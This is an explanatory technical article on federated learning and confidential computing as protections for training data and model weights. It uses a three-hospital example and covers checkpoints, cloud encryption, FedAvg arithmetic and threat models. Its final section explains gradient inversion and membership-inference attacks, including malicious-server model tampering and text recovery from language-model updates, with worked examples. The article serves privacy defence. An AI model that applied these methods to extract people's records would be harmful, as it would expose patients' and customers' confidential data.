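# Federated learning and confidential computing as protections for AI training data and model weights

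## What needs protecting while a model is being built

Federated learning and confidential computing are two techniques for training a machine-learning model on data whose owners cannot or will not share it in readable form. In federated learning, each owner keeps its records on its own systems, and the training happens there. Confidential computing may let the records leave those systems, but only to enter an isolated part of a computer that even the computer's operator should be unable to read. The same hardware can also hide the model, which matters to a company that has spent heavily on building it.

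Suppose three hospitals want a model that helps diagnose a disease. Hospital A has 1,000 patient records, Hospital B has 3,000 and Hospital C has 6,000. They would build a better model together than any of them could alone, but privacy law limits what they may share. A model developer owns a model that would make a good starting point. It wants to improve that model with the hospitals' data without giving the model away. The developer rents its machines from a cloud company.

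*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) discusses a very similar coalition and reports that such groups now pool their records in a cloud account that complies with HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. They rely on access controls, logging, ordinary encryption and data-use agreements. This gives them the accuracy of training on all the data in one place, but they have to trust the cloud company.

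### Weights, gradients and checkpoints

A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions, and the model weights are, roughly, the numbers it multiplies by. Training finds good values for them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research institute RAND, explains why a thief would target the weights first. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense. The thief still needs enough computing power to run the model and the architecture (the plan of how the network's layers fit together), which the structure of the weights may reveal. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, where a token is a word or part of one.

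Training changes the weights in small steps. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, describe the loop. A forward pass runs a batch of records through the model and computes the loss, a single number for how wrong the answers were. A backward pass computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would change if that weight went up slightly. An optimizer then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In its plainest form the step is

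w_new = w_old − η · g

where w stands for all the weights, g for the gradient and η for the size of the step.

The gradient contains one number for each trainable weight in the model, and those numbers depend on the records in the batch. For example, if a linear model predicts p = w·x from a record x, the right answer is y, and the loss is (p − y)², then the gradient is 2(p − y)·x, which is the record multiplied by a single number. Deeper networks mix the values far more thoroughly, but the example shows why a gradient needs protecting even though it looks like a list of meaningless numbers. In federated learning, each participant sends back either a gradient or the resulting change in the weights, and both are called updates.

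Large training runs also crash often. Han and colleagues cite 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected failures, during 54 days of Meta's Llama 3 training. So the training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of everything it needs to resume. At 16-bit precision each weight takes 2 bytes. Adam, a common optimizer, adds a 32-bit master copy of the weight and two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square, at 4 bytes each, for a total of 14 bytes per weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, the weights alone take up 14 GB and a full checkpoint takes up 98 GB. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) also attributes most of a checkpoint's size to the optimizer, and adds that training cannot restart properly without that part. A thief who gets a full checkpoint can continue training where the developer stopped, and the running average of the gradient may hold some trace of the latest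 batches of training data.

The records themselves also need protecting. RAND left training data out of its analysis, partly because developers of large language models often scrape it from public sources or buy it, and so don't have exclusive control over it. The hospitals, by contrast, are the only ones who have their records, and they cannot recall a medical history once it has leaked.

### Following the data through a development environment

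Encryption turns readable data, or plaintext, into ciphertext that only the holder of a key can turn back. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), published by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, divides data into three states: at rest in storage, in transit across a network, and in use while a processor works on it. Encrypting stored data and network traffic is now routine, but the protection it gives depends on who holds the key.

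Ordinarily, the developer pools the hospitals' records in the cloud. Amazon's SageMaker AI, a commercial service for building models, is a convenient example because AWS, Amazon's cloud business, publishes the service's default settings.

The records first arrive in storage. According to AWS's *Protect Data at Rest Using Encryption*, AWS automatically encrypts model-building data, notebooks, model files and job output with a key that it manages. This protects them if someone steals a disk, but much less against AWS itself, which manages the key. A customer can choose its own key to control more tightly which accounts can decrypt the data, but any job that uses the data still has to decrypt it.

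Next, during data preparation, scripts strip out names, convert units, fill gaps and split the records into a training set and a test set, all of which requires the records to be in memory in plaintext. If the job runs on several machines, the traffic between them can consist of patient records, and it may be readable too. According to AWS's *Protecting Data in Transit with Encryption*, the service leaves communication between the nodes of a distributed processing job unencrypted unless the customer requests encryption.

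Machines in the training cluster hold batches of records, the weights and the gradients in plaintext while the processors work. They must constantly exchange results, and encrypting this traffic between nodes is also optional. AWS's *Protect Communications Between ML Compute Instances in a Distributed Training Job* notes that the traffic usually carries information about the model, such as weights, rather than the training dataset. Leaving it unencrypted is therefore a greater risk to the developer than to the hospitals, but the hospitals still face some risk because gradients derive from records. Encryption can lengthen training and raise its cost, but AWS calls it best practice for healthcare, and it should be on for the three hospitals.

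Checkpoints put copies of the weights in more places. The system that Han and colleagues built keeps some copies in the memory of the machine that made them, some in the memory of a neighbouring machine, and some in remote storage. Storage encryption protects only the copies in remote storage. On a large cluster, each processor saves only its own slice of the model, so a thief with access to one machine gets a fragment, while the remote store holds all the slices.

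It is easy to overlook notebooks, the interactive documents in which data scientists try out code and look at data in plaintext. AWS's *Notebook instances, SageMaker AI jobs, and Endpoints* contrasts them with training jobs, whose machines the service tears down after uploading the output. When a user stops a notebook, the service takes a snapshot of its storage volume and keeps it until someone permanently terminates the notebook. A few hundred records saved there for a quick look in March may still be there in November, encrypted but available to anyone who can reopen the notebook.

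During evaluation, the weights, the test records and their correct diagnoses are all in one machine's memory, again in plaintext. The results also need protection, because a file that lists the model's mistakes patient by patient is itself a set of medical records.

### Why ordinary training needs plaintext

Ordinary encryption is designed to destroy the arithmetic relations between numbers. A forward pass might multiply a patient's blood pressure by a weight, but multiplying their ciphertexts gives a result that decrypts to nonsense. The processor must therefore work on the unencrypted numbers. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* states that data and models "must eventually be decrypted in system memory". On a normal machine, whoever controls the operating system can read that memory.

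Fully homomorphic encryption is an exception. It is a kind of encryption that preserves arithmetic, so that adding or multiplying ciphertexts does the same to the numbers inside. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FELID*, used it to fine-tune a small language model, which means training an existing model further on new data. The data owner encrypts its examples and keeps the key. The server runs the forward pass, evaluates the loss and updates the trainable weights without decrypting anything. (Most of the model stays frozen, and the server holds that part in plaintext, so the method hides the data from the server and does not hide the starting weights.)

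Computing on encrypted data is very slow. Each multiplication uses up part of a ciphertext's tolerance for noise, and once that is gone, the server has to refresh the ciphertext through a slow operation called bootstrapping, or decryption fails. Some standard steps in a language model are so hard to compute under encryption that designers replace them with easier ones. With all their improvements, Zhang and colleagues needed 650 seconds to process one batch of 16 examples through a two-layer model, which was 8 times faster than the best earlier system.

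*The Art of Mixology* (2026) reports that the earlier system took 67.1 hours for a single pass through a standard dataset on eight graphics cards. Scaling that up to the 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B, which is still a small language model, gives an optimistic estimate of about 47 minutes per example. At that rate, one pass over the hospitals' 10,000 records would take 326 days. If the eightfold speed-up carried over, it would still take about 41 days, and training usually needs several passes.

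Encrypted use of a finished model is slow too. *Energy Consumption of TLS, Searchable Encryption and Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) reports that it takes 100,000 times the resources of plaintext computation for neural networks, but only 100 times for linear models. A hospital could reasonably consider encrypted scoring with a simple risk formula. Training a neural network of any size requires somebody's machine to process plaintext, so the practical choice is whose machine to use and who can look inside it.

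### Moving the processing, or closing the machine

Federated learning changes where the data is processed. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a setting in which several clients solve a learning problem together under a central server, each storing its raw data locally and sending only narrowly scoped updates for immediate aggregation. The clients may be up to ten billion phones or about 2 to 100 organisations. The second variant is called cross-silo, and it is the one the three hospitals use. Hospital A trains on its 1,000 records in its own building and sends an update to the developer's coordinating server, which combines it with the updates from B and C and sends out the new model for another round. A's records are still in plaintext during training, but on A's machine. The European Union's data-protection briefing *Federated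 Learning* (2025) lists three places where personal data may still be present: the client's device, the exchanged updates and the model. Federated learning also exposes the developer's weights in a way that pooling did not, because they are now sent to every hospital.

The Consortium defines confidential computing as protecting data in use by computing inside a hardware-based, attested trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE is an isolated area whose memory the host's operating system and administrators should be unable to read. "Attested" means that the hardware signs a statement of what code is running there, which the hospitals can check before they send anything. They then send all 10,000 records, encrypted, to one cloud machine, which decrypts them only inside the TEE and releases only the trained model. Allen and colleagues see this as a simpler alternative to federated learning,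 with less communication and no loss of accuracy from splitting up the data. But they warn that researchers keep finding side channels in such hardware, which are ways to infer secrets from outside, for instance by timing the computation.

### Who must not see what

NVIDIA describes three parties in shared computing that distrust one another. The model's owner fears for the weights, the data's owner fears for the data, and the company that runs the machines fears malicious code from its customers. The hospital case has more parties, and each has a different relation to each asset.

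| Party | Patient records | Updates | Model weights | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data owner (say, Hospital A) | Sees its own | Sees its own | May train with them; must not keep or pass on a copy | Needs to check it; must not alter it |
| Other participants (Hospitals B and C) | Must not see A's | Must not see A's | Same limits as A | Same as A |
| Model developer | Must not see any | Should see only the combined update | Owns the starting weights | Owns it; must not change it after the hospitals have approved it |
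| Cloud operator | Must not see any | Must not see any | Must not see them | Must not alter it or read its secret parts |
| Outside intruder | Must not see any | Must not see any | Must not see them | Must not see or alter it |
| Authorised staff | See only their own employer's, as the job requires | Must not see a single hospital's, except their own employer's | Use them through a restricted interface; make no copies | See only the parts they work on |

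Some of these restrictions are much harder to enforce than others. A hospital that trains the model on its own ordinary server has the weights in that server's memory, so only a contract and good faith stop it from keeping a copy. Preventing copying by the developer's staff should be easier. RAND observes that most uses of a model do not require free access to the full weights, which makes it feasible to put a copy-resistant interface between the staff and the weights.

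The column for updates is there because the protection federated learning gives is easy to overstate. In the British government guidance *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit tells organisations to assess whether an attacker could observe gradients, a single client's update, or the way the model changes over time. Every hospital can observe how the model changes, because it receives each successive model and the difference between two successive models is the combined update.

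The hospitals want to read the training code, because a program that copied records into its output would defeat every other protection, but the developer may regard parts of the code as a trade secret. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) examines the know-how behind AI systems as an asset separate from the weights and identifies 44 routes of attack. This know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and it can leak through a conversation or a glimpsed screen. Encryption and isolated hardware can protect a file of code, but they do little to stop an engineer from revealing know-how at a conference.

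A party's behavior matters as much as its identity. *Threats to Federated Learning* (2020) distinguishes semi-honest (or honest-but-curious) adversaries from malicious ones. A semi-honest adversary follows the protocol exactly but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A malicious adversary may deviate from the protocol in any way, such as by changing, replaying or omitting messages.

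An honest but curious developer combines the three updates correctly on its coordinating server but keeps a copy of Hospital A's to study later. A malicious developer might send Hospital A a model altered so that the update reveals more. *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024) lists changing the model's parameters and architecture among the ways to do this. The hospitals need the same scrutiny, since Hospital C might compare successive models out of curiosity or send a corrupt update to sabotage the result. Parties can also collude, which is a real weakness in a group of three. If B and C know the sum of all the updates, they can subtract their own to get A's.

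Security claims usually hold for only one kind of behaviour. Zhang and colleagues designed their encrypted training for an honest-but-curious server, one that follows the protocol but may try to read the data, and it keeps the records secret from such a server. But the Confidential Computing Consortium, comparing homomorphic encryption with TEEs, notes that the encryption does not by itself prove that the server carried out the right operations. A cloud company could spoil the hospitals' model by running a different training program on the ciphertexts, without reading any records.

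## Running a federated training round

Federated averaging, or FedAvg, is the usual procedure for federated learning. McMahan, Moore and colleagues developed it at Google for training on phones and described it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). Each client trains its own copy of the model for a while, and then the coordinating server averages the copies. The three hospitals can use the same procedure with few changes.

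### Before the first round

The hospitals' records must have the same fields in the same units. The European Union briefing's term for this is horizontal data, which means every client has the same kind of information about different people. If Hospital A had blood tests and Hospital B had scans of the same patients, the data would be vertical, and plain averaging would fail because the two hospitals could not train the same model.

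Matching the fields can take a lot of work. Sheikhalishahi, Kaspar and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning for Predicting Successful Mechanical Ventilation Weaning*, mapped 39 clinical variables from five intensive-care databases onto common codes and units before training. The databases still differed widely in how often they recorded each value.

The hospitals also need software to connect them, such as NVIDIA FLARE. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (Roth, Tickoo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to set it up. An administrator generates a signed startup kit for the server and one for each client. Each kit contains configuration files, credentials and certificates. Someone then submits a job, made up of the model, the training script and the settings, and FLARE sends it to every client. The job's code will run next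 to patient records, so each hospital should read it before letting it run.

Hospital firewalls usually block connections from outside, and IT departments are reluctant to allow them. In *Nationwide federated learning for histopathology*, Babendererde, Lemke and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem with a reverse proxy. This relay sits outside the firewalls and forwards all traffic between the server and the clients, so none of the three hospitals had to open a port.

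At this stage each hospital holds its own records and the training code, and the developer's server holds the starting weights.

### One round, step by step

The server begins by choosing which clients will take part. This step doesn't give anyone new data or model weights. With many clients, a small fraction is enough. In one of McMahan and colleagues' tests with 100 simulated clients, going from one client per round to ten cut the number of rounds from 316 to 87, but using all 100 only cut it to 70. When the only clients are three hospitals, there is no reason to leave any out.

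Next, the server sends the current model to the chosen clients. Each of these hospitals now has a complete copy of the developer's weights, and keeping the weights secret from them would require additional protections.

Each hospital then trains its copy on its own records in the ordinary way. If B is the number of records in a batch and E is the number of passes through the data, a hospital with n_k records takes E · n_k / B steps. With batches of 50 and a single pass, Hospital A takes 20 steps, Hospital B takes 60 and Hospital C takes 120. Each hospital now has a different model, and the server still has only the one it sent out.

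The hospitals return their updates, in this case the changes in the weights. Some systems send the trained weights instead, which exposes just as much because the server can subtract the weights it sent out to get the changes. The server now holds three separate updates and knows which hospital sent each one. The privacy risk is highest at this point in the round, because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training records from an update.

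Finally, the server averages the updates, giving each client a share equal to its fraction of the records:

w_new = w_old + Σ (n_k / n) · Δ_k

where Δ_k is client k's update and n is the total number of records among the clients taking part. The hospitals have 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 records, so their shares are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Suppose one weight stands at 1.50, and the hospitals' updates to it are +0.20, −0.10 and +0.05. The combined update is

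0.1 × 0.20 + 0.3 × (−0.10) + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.02 − 0.03 + 0.03 = +0.02

and the new value is 1.52. The server does this for every weight, sends out the new model and starts again. It stops after a fixed number of rounds or when the model is good enough.

Averaging can fail when the models start from different weights. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks and found that their average was worse than either network when they started from different random weights, but better than either when they started from the same weights. FedAvg meets this condition because all clients start each round from the same model.

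Once the hospitals have received the new model, the holdings are as follows.

| | Hospital A | Hospitals B and C | Coordinating server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records | Its own 1,000 | Each its own | None |
| Separate updates | Its own | Each its own | All three |
| Combined update | Can work it out from two successive models | Same | Yes |
| Model weights | The current model, and any earlier ones it kept | Same | Every version |
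| Record counts | Its own, and perhaps the total | Same | All three |

The raw records have not moved, but information derived from them has. If Hospital A knows its share is 0.1, it can subtract its own 0.02 from the combined update and learn that the other two contributions cancelled out on this weight. If the developer rents the coordinating server, whoever controls that machine can read everything in the last column. McMahan and colleagues point out that there is no reason to store updates after applying them, but the procedure does not require the server to delete them. The software may also send out more than the algorithm requires. In Roth and colleagues' system, every client logged its training metrics to a central server during the rounds.

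### Many phones or a few institutions

Whether training runs on phones or at institutions usually depends on where the data already is. Phones suit tasks like predicting the next word, where the data originates on the phone and the user supplies the right answer by typing it, but they are difficult to train on. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that in Google's, Apple's and Meta's systems, a phone trains only when it is idle, has enough power and is on an unmetered network, and it may well drop out before finishing.

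Institutions have servers, larger datasets than phones, and staff who can secure them, and all of them can take part in every round. They are also easier to identify. FedAvg does not require the sender's identity, so McMahan and colleagues suggest that phones could send their updates through an anonymising network such as Tor. This would not hide the hospitals, because the server needs each hospital's record count to compute the average, and the count of 1,000 identifies Hospital A.

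### How much to train between rounds

More local training in each round reduces the number of rounds needed, and therefore the traffic. McMahan and colleagues gave each of 100 simulated clients 600 images of handwritten digits and used ten clients per round. Their network needed 626 rounds to reach 99% accuracy when each client computed one gradient per round, but only 18 when each client made 20 passes over its images in batches of ten.

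That was with the images shuffled, so that every client had a similar mixture of digits. The researchers also sorted the images so that most clients had only two different digits. The same change then cut the rounds from 483 to 173, and some of the intermediate settings were slower than sending a single gradient. (Uneven data is not always a handicap. A model trained on Shakespeare's plays, with one client for each speaking role, gained even more from local training than it did on evenly shuffled text.)

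Local training can pull the clients' copies of the model towards different solutions, a problem called client drift. Suppose two clients with equally many records train a single weight w. The first client's loss is w², which is lowest at 0, and the second's is 9(w − 1)², which is lowest at 1. The loss on the pooled data is the average of the two and is lowest at 0.9. If each client takes one small gradient step per round, the shared weight moves towards 0.9. In the extreme case where each client trains until it reaches its own minimum, they return 0 and 1 in every round, and the average stays at 0.5.

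FedProx, a variant of FedAvg, counters drift by adding a penalty, (μ/2)·‖w − w_old‖², to each client's loss. The penalty grows as the local weights move away from the model the server sent. In FedOpt, the server treats the combined update as a gradient and feeds it to an optimizer. Roth and colleagues found no real gain from either method in their fraud experiment, and they attribute this to the similarity of the banks' data. They recommend FedAvg as the default when the clients differ moderately, and the more complex methods when data types or volumes are very uneven.

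Another remedy is to let each site fine-tune the finished model on its own records. In *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia*, this improved both FedAvg and FedProx on three of four prediction tasks. Each site then has a slightly different model that needs separate testing.

One local pass per round is a sensible starting point for the hospitals. Their connections are much better than a phone's, so they have less to gain from reducing the number of rounds. In McMahan and colleagues' largest language experiment, one pass also did slightly better than five.

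### Full updates or small adapters

Sending an update to every weight is practical for a small diagnostic network but can be slow for a language model with 7 billion weights. Each update is as large as the weights themselves, 14 GB. One hospital in Babendererde and colleagues' study had a connection that sometimes fell to 30 megabits per second. At that speed, sending one update would take about an hour, and receiving the next model would take another.

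A low-rank adapter is much smaller. The client freezes the original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, P and Q, whose product it adds to W. If W is 4,096 × 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 adapter has a 4,096 × 8 matrix and an 8 × 4,096 matrix, which together contain 65,536 numbers, or 1/256 as many. At that ratio, the hour becomes about 15 seconds. The optimizer also needs far less memory because it keeps running averages only for the weights that change.

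Averaging adapters can introduce an error that averaging full weights does not. Suppose P and Q are single numbers, both equal to 1 at one client and both equal to 3 at another. The products are 1 and 9, which average to 5, but if the server averages P and Q separately, it gets 2 and 2, whose product is 4. Freezing Q at the same value for every client and training only P removes the error but makes the adapter somewhat less flexible.

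Adapters don't keep the model secret either, because every hospital still needs the frozen weights to run the forward and backward passes. Phones need those weights too, so adapters only partly solve the problem there. Daly and colleagues reported in 2024 that federated systems could reliably train only models with millions of weights, and that the phones' memory and computing power had become the main bottleneck.

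### When a client is missing or counts for too much

Federated learning systems that train on phones are designed to handle dropouts. Daly and colleagues describe two approaches. Google's system selects more phones than it needs and continues without the ones that fail, while Meta's accepts updates asynchronously, so training doesn't have to wait for the slowest phone.

With three hospitals, a missing client can reverse the direction of an update. If Hospital C's connection fails, A and B have shares of 0.25 and 0.75, and the combined update in the earlier example becomes 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × (−0.10) = −0.025, which moves the weight in the opposite direction. The server should normally wait for C, even though a round then takes as long as the slowest hospital needs. Occasional connection problems don't necessarily do lasting harm, however. Babendererde and colleagues saw accuracy drop because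 of the slow connection, but it recovered within ten passes.

The server could also weight every hospital equally, which would have given +0.05 in the example instead of +0.02. Weighting by records makes the result closer to pooled training, but the weights depend on what counts as a record. In Sheikhalishahi and colleagues' data, one Swiss database supplied 57% of the 223,277 episodes because its monitors took readings every few minutes. Hospitals whose equipment differs that much might do better to count patients. The server also has to trust the counts that hospitals report, so a hospital that exaggerates its number gains influence over the model.

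### Federated, local and pooled training compared

Roth and colleagues, who include staff of NVIDIA and several large banks, simulated five banks with 200,000 synthetic payments each. Between 0.5% and 0.6% of the payments were fraudulent. The simulation included four types of fraud, such as a large payment from a new account, and no bank had examples of all four in its training data. The researchers trained a small network for 20 rounds, with each bank making one pass over its own data per round. They measured the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of frauds caught, and runs from 0 to 1.

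Babendererde and colleagues trained models to outline cancerous tissue on microscope slides at university hospitals in Cologne, Essen and Leipzig, with the server in Darmstadt. Their network and firewalls were real, but the slides came from public datasets. They evaluated the models with the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the model's outline and the correct one. Sheikhalishahi and colleagues used real records from 24,521 patients to predict whether doctors could successfully reduce ventilator support, but ran all the "sites" on one machine. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen successful case above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one.

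| Project | Measure | Local | Federated | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and colleagues | F1 | 0.643 | 0.903 | 0.925 |
| Babendererde and colleagues | Dice | Below federated | 0.754 | 0.719 |
| Sheikhalishahi and colleagues | AUROC | 0.68 to 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.81 |

The fraud result is less impressive than it looks because the design favours collaboration. A bank that trains alone is bound to do badly on a type of fraud that is missing from its data, while federated training lets it learn from banks that have that data. The shared model scored above 0.94 on types that a client had never had. The simulation did not include the way real fraudsters adapt or the differences in size between real banks.

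The cancer comparison used only 12 training cases, so it is weak evidence that federated training beats pooling and better evidence that the hospitals could run the system. Scores also differed between the sites, which the average does not show. Cologne scored 0.822, while Leipzig, whose slides came from a different hospital's laboratory, scored 0.691. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) lists such unexpected imbalances in accuracy among the method's drawbacks.

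In the ventilator study, federated training scored 0.07 lower in AUROC than pooled training, and some hospitals did better with their own local model. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since the researchers averaged the federated score over the sites but tested the pooled model on all the data together. They also used decision trees, which clients combine by collecting one another's trees rather than averaging weights, so the result is not direct evidence against FedAvg. In the HIV study, the best federated method came close to pooling on every task. For tuberculosis, the scores were 0.831 for local training, 0.844 for federated and 0.848 for pooled.

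Small sites probably have the most to gain. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) compared federated with local models at 21 Brazilian hospitals and found that the substantial improvements were concentrated in those with fewer than 500 patients. idw's *KI in der Kindermedizin* (2026), a press release on a German science news service, describes a pediatric case with very small sites. Researchers adapted an X-ray model to newborns by training it on one hospital's data after another, using nearly 3,000 images from 30 intensive-care units in 20 countries, or about 100 per unit. The average error in locating a breathing tube fell from 4.30 cm, for models trained on adults, to 0.67 cm. The release gives no figure for pooled training, which privacy rules would have made difficult.

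Our three hospitals each have more than 500 patients, and Hospital C, which contributes most, may gain least. Each hospital should first train a local model and keep its own test set, so it can tell whether joining was worth it.

### The European Data Protection Supervisor's assessment

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, wrote the European Union briefing with Spain's data-protection agency. The briefing is a technical description, not official EDPS policy, but it shows how regulators are likely to approach a project like the hospitals'.

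In the two agencies' view, sending updates instead of records fits the legal principle of data minimisation, and each hospital keeps control over who uses its records and for what. They also consider a single breach very unlikely to expose everyone's data, because there is no central store. The agencies expect these advantages to help a project justify processing sensitive data such as medical records.

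Federated training raises concerns about data quality and security. Nobody can compare different hospitals' records directly, so errors and bias are harder to find. The server can ask for statistics about each dataset, or test whether a client's update improves the model, but both check the data only indirectly. A federated system also has more machines and transfers to defend than a central one, and an attacker can pick the weakest. A client with false records, or one that tampers with its update, can damage the model for everybody.

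The agencies consider reconstructing records from updates complicated and feasible for only a fraction of the data, but they reject the assumption that updates or finished models are anonymous. Before training starts, the hospitals would have to assess case by case whether the local models they exchange and the final model are anonymous.

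## Measuring what model updates reveal about the data

Gradient inversion reconstructs training records from a client's update. In the hospital project, whoever runs the coordinating server is best placed to try it, because all three updates arrive there separately.

### How a gradient gives away a record

Take one neuron in the first layer of a network. It multiplies each value in the record x by a weight, adds a further number called the bias, and passes on the result, z = w·x + b. Let e be the error at this neuron, meaning the rate at which the loss would change if z went up slightly. The neuron's part of the gradient is then

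gradient for the weights = e · x

gradient for the bias = e

Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the record x. For example, if the record is (3, 5, 2) and the error is 0.4, the weight gradient is (1.2, 2.0, 0.8) and the bias gradient is 0.4. Anyone who sees both gradients can divide 1.2, 2.0 and 0.8 by 0.4 and recover the record exactly, without knowing anything about the rest of the network.

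Batches make this harder. If a second record, (1, 1, 4), has an error of 0.2, it adds (0.2, 0.2, 0.8) to the weight gradient and 0.2 to the bias gradient, bringing the totals to (1.4, 2.2, 1.6) and 0.6. The ratio is now (2.33, 3.67, 2.67), which matches neither record. Averaging over the batch instead of adding halves both totals and leaves the ratio unchanged. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that the ratio is a sum of the records, each weighted by its share of the total error. Here the shares are two-thirds and one-third. Errors can also be negative, and if the second error were −0.2, the ratio would be (5, 9, 0), which doesn't lie between the two records.

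Many networks apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative results with zero, after each layer. A record that produces a negative result at a neuron adds nothing to that neuron's gradients. So if only one record in a batch produces a positive result at a neuron, the neuron's gradients reveal that record, however large the batch is.

### Diagnoses, group counts and membership

An attacker can learn something sensitive without recovering a whole record. A classification model assigns a probability to each possible answer. With the usual loss function, the error for each answer is its probability, minus 1 if that answer is correct. If the model gives three diagnoses probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the third is correct, the errors are 0.2, 0.5 and −0.7, so the negative error identifies the patient's diagnosis.

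*Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy* (Zhu, Huang and Xie, 2024) traces how later methods extended this trick from one record to a batch. The number of records with a given diagnosis equals the sum of the predicted probabilities for it minus the sum of the errors at that output. The attacker can read the sum of the errors from the bias gradient but has to estimate the probabilities. Suppose Hospital A sends the gradient for a batch of 50 patients. The errors for "disease present" add up to −8, and the attacker estimates that the predicted probabilities average about 0.1 per patient, or 5 in total. The batch then contains about 13 patients with the disease. A hospital may want to keep that count confidential even if no individual patient is identifiable.

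The same arithmetic can help with membership inference, which means determining whether a particular record was in the data. With the two records above, every neuron's weight gradient lies on the plane through zero, (3, 5, 2) and (1, 1, 4). An attacker who suspects that (1, 0, 0) was in the batch can rule it out because it is not on that plane. This only works when the batch has fewer records than each record has values. Three records with three values each would normally span the whole space, so the attacker could not rule out any candidate.

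### Three families of attack

Diana and colleagues sort gradient inversion attacks into optimisation-based, analytic and generative ones. An optimisation-based attack starts with a random dummy record x′, computes its gradient on the same model, and compares the result with the client's gradient g. It then adjusts the dummy, often thousands of times, to solve

x′ = argmin ‖∇L(x′) − g‖²

*Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019) introduced this method. It worked for small batches and simple networks, according to *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Later versions infer the labels first, compare the directions of the two gradients instead of the distance between them, or favour images in which neighbouring pixels are similar.

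Analytic attacks solve equations, as in the division above. They can recover a record exactly, but they have to separate the records in a batch first. Generative attacks use a model that produces images and search only among the images it can produce, which makes high-resolution images more manageable. However, the result may come more from the generator than from the client's data. Zhu, Huang and Xie suspected that this was true of one generative attack that seemed to work in their tests.

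An honest-but-curious server applies these methods to the updates it normally receives, while a malicious server can first alter the model so that the updates reveal more about the data.

### When the server alters the model

Suppose the server gives two first-layer neurons the same weights, (1, 0, 0), so that both depend only on the first value in a record, and sets their biases to 0 and −2. The first neuron responds to both records in the example, so its ratio is the blend. The second responds only to records whose first value is above 2, so its ratio is exactly (3, 5, 2). If each record has the same error at both neurons, the server can subtract the second neuron's gradients from the first's. That leaves a weight gradient of (0.2, 0.2, 0.8) and a bias gradient of 0.2, and dividing the first by the second gives the other record, (1, 1, 4).

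With more neurons and several rounds, the server can cut the range of values into thinner slices until each contains one record. An earlier attack of this kind recovered up to 1,024 photographs from a single batch in ten rounds. It had no way to check whether a slice held one record or several, so it stopped cutting at a fixed thickness and sometimes returned a blend. People can usually see that a blend of two photographs is wrong, but a blended row such as (2.33, 3.67, 2.67) could pass for a real row in a table. This has made tabular data seem less vulnerable.

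Diana and colleagues' attack, VGIA, adds an algebraic test that certifies when a slice contains exactly one record. The server can then stop dividing that slice and use the neurons on other slices. In a small example, VGIA separated all the records in 4 rounds with 12 cuts, while the earlier attack took 6 rounds and 18 cuts. On tabular benchmarks with large batches, it recovered complete records exactly, including the value the model was learning to predict. The attacker must know each field's possible range but doesn't need similar data of its own.

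VGIA assumes that each client computes one gradient over its whole batch and accepts the model without checking it. The first assumption doesn't hold for the hospitals, which take at least 20 steps per round. They could also check the model by inspecting its weights, since a first layer full of neurons with the same weights and different biases is suspicious. In *SoK*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) consider attacks by malicious servers unrealistic because clients can easily detect such changes to the model. But a hospital has this protection only if it inspects the model, and some researchers have worked on making the changes harder to spot.

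### Recovering text from language models

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers called an embedding. In the first layers, the weight gradient is a sum of embeddings multiplied by errors, so the tokens in a batch confine it to a small region of a space with thousands of dimensions, as the two records above confined it to a plane. DAGER, a 2024 attack, checks each token in the vocabulary and keeps only those whose embeddings lie in that region.

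DAGER has trouble when several long texts share a batch. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) addresses this in three stages. It first builds a pool of likely tokens, using the way the model's attention layers split the gradient into separate parts. It then assembles the tokens into candidate sentences with help from a language model. Finally, it computes each candidate's gradient and looks for the few candidates whose gradients add up to the gradient the client sent. Removing this last stage hurt the results most.

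Li and Li tested SOMP on GPT-J-6B, a model with 6 billion weights, using film reviews of up to 512 tokens. They scored the reconstructions out of 100 with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in the original and the reconstruction. With 4 reviews per batch, SOMP scored 89.3 and DAGER 58.4. With 16, SOMP scored 76.4 and DAGER 31.6. Both did well on shorter texts, with little difference between them. SOMP still recovered meaningful text from batches of 128, and substantial information when clients trained for several steps before sending an update. The attack also takes little computing power. On the smaller GPT-2, a batch of 16 reviews took about 11 minutes on a consumer graphics card with the fastest settings.

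*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness in DAGER, whose test is pass or fail, so a slight disturbance to the gradient can make it reject the right tokens. TIGER starts with random embeddings and gradually moves them closer to the region that the gradient reveals, so a small disturbance changes the result only a little. In models that process text from left to right, TIGER can recover a text one token at a time, because each position depends only on the ones before it.

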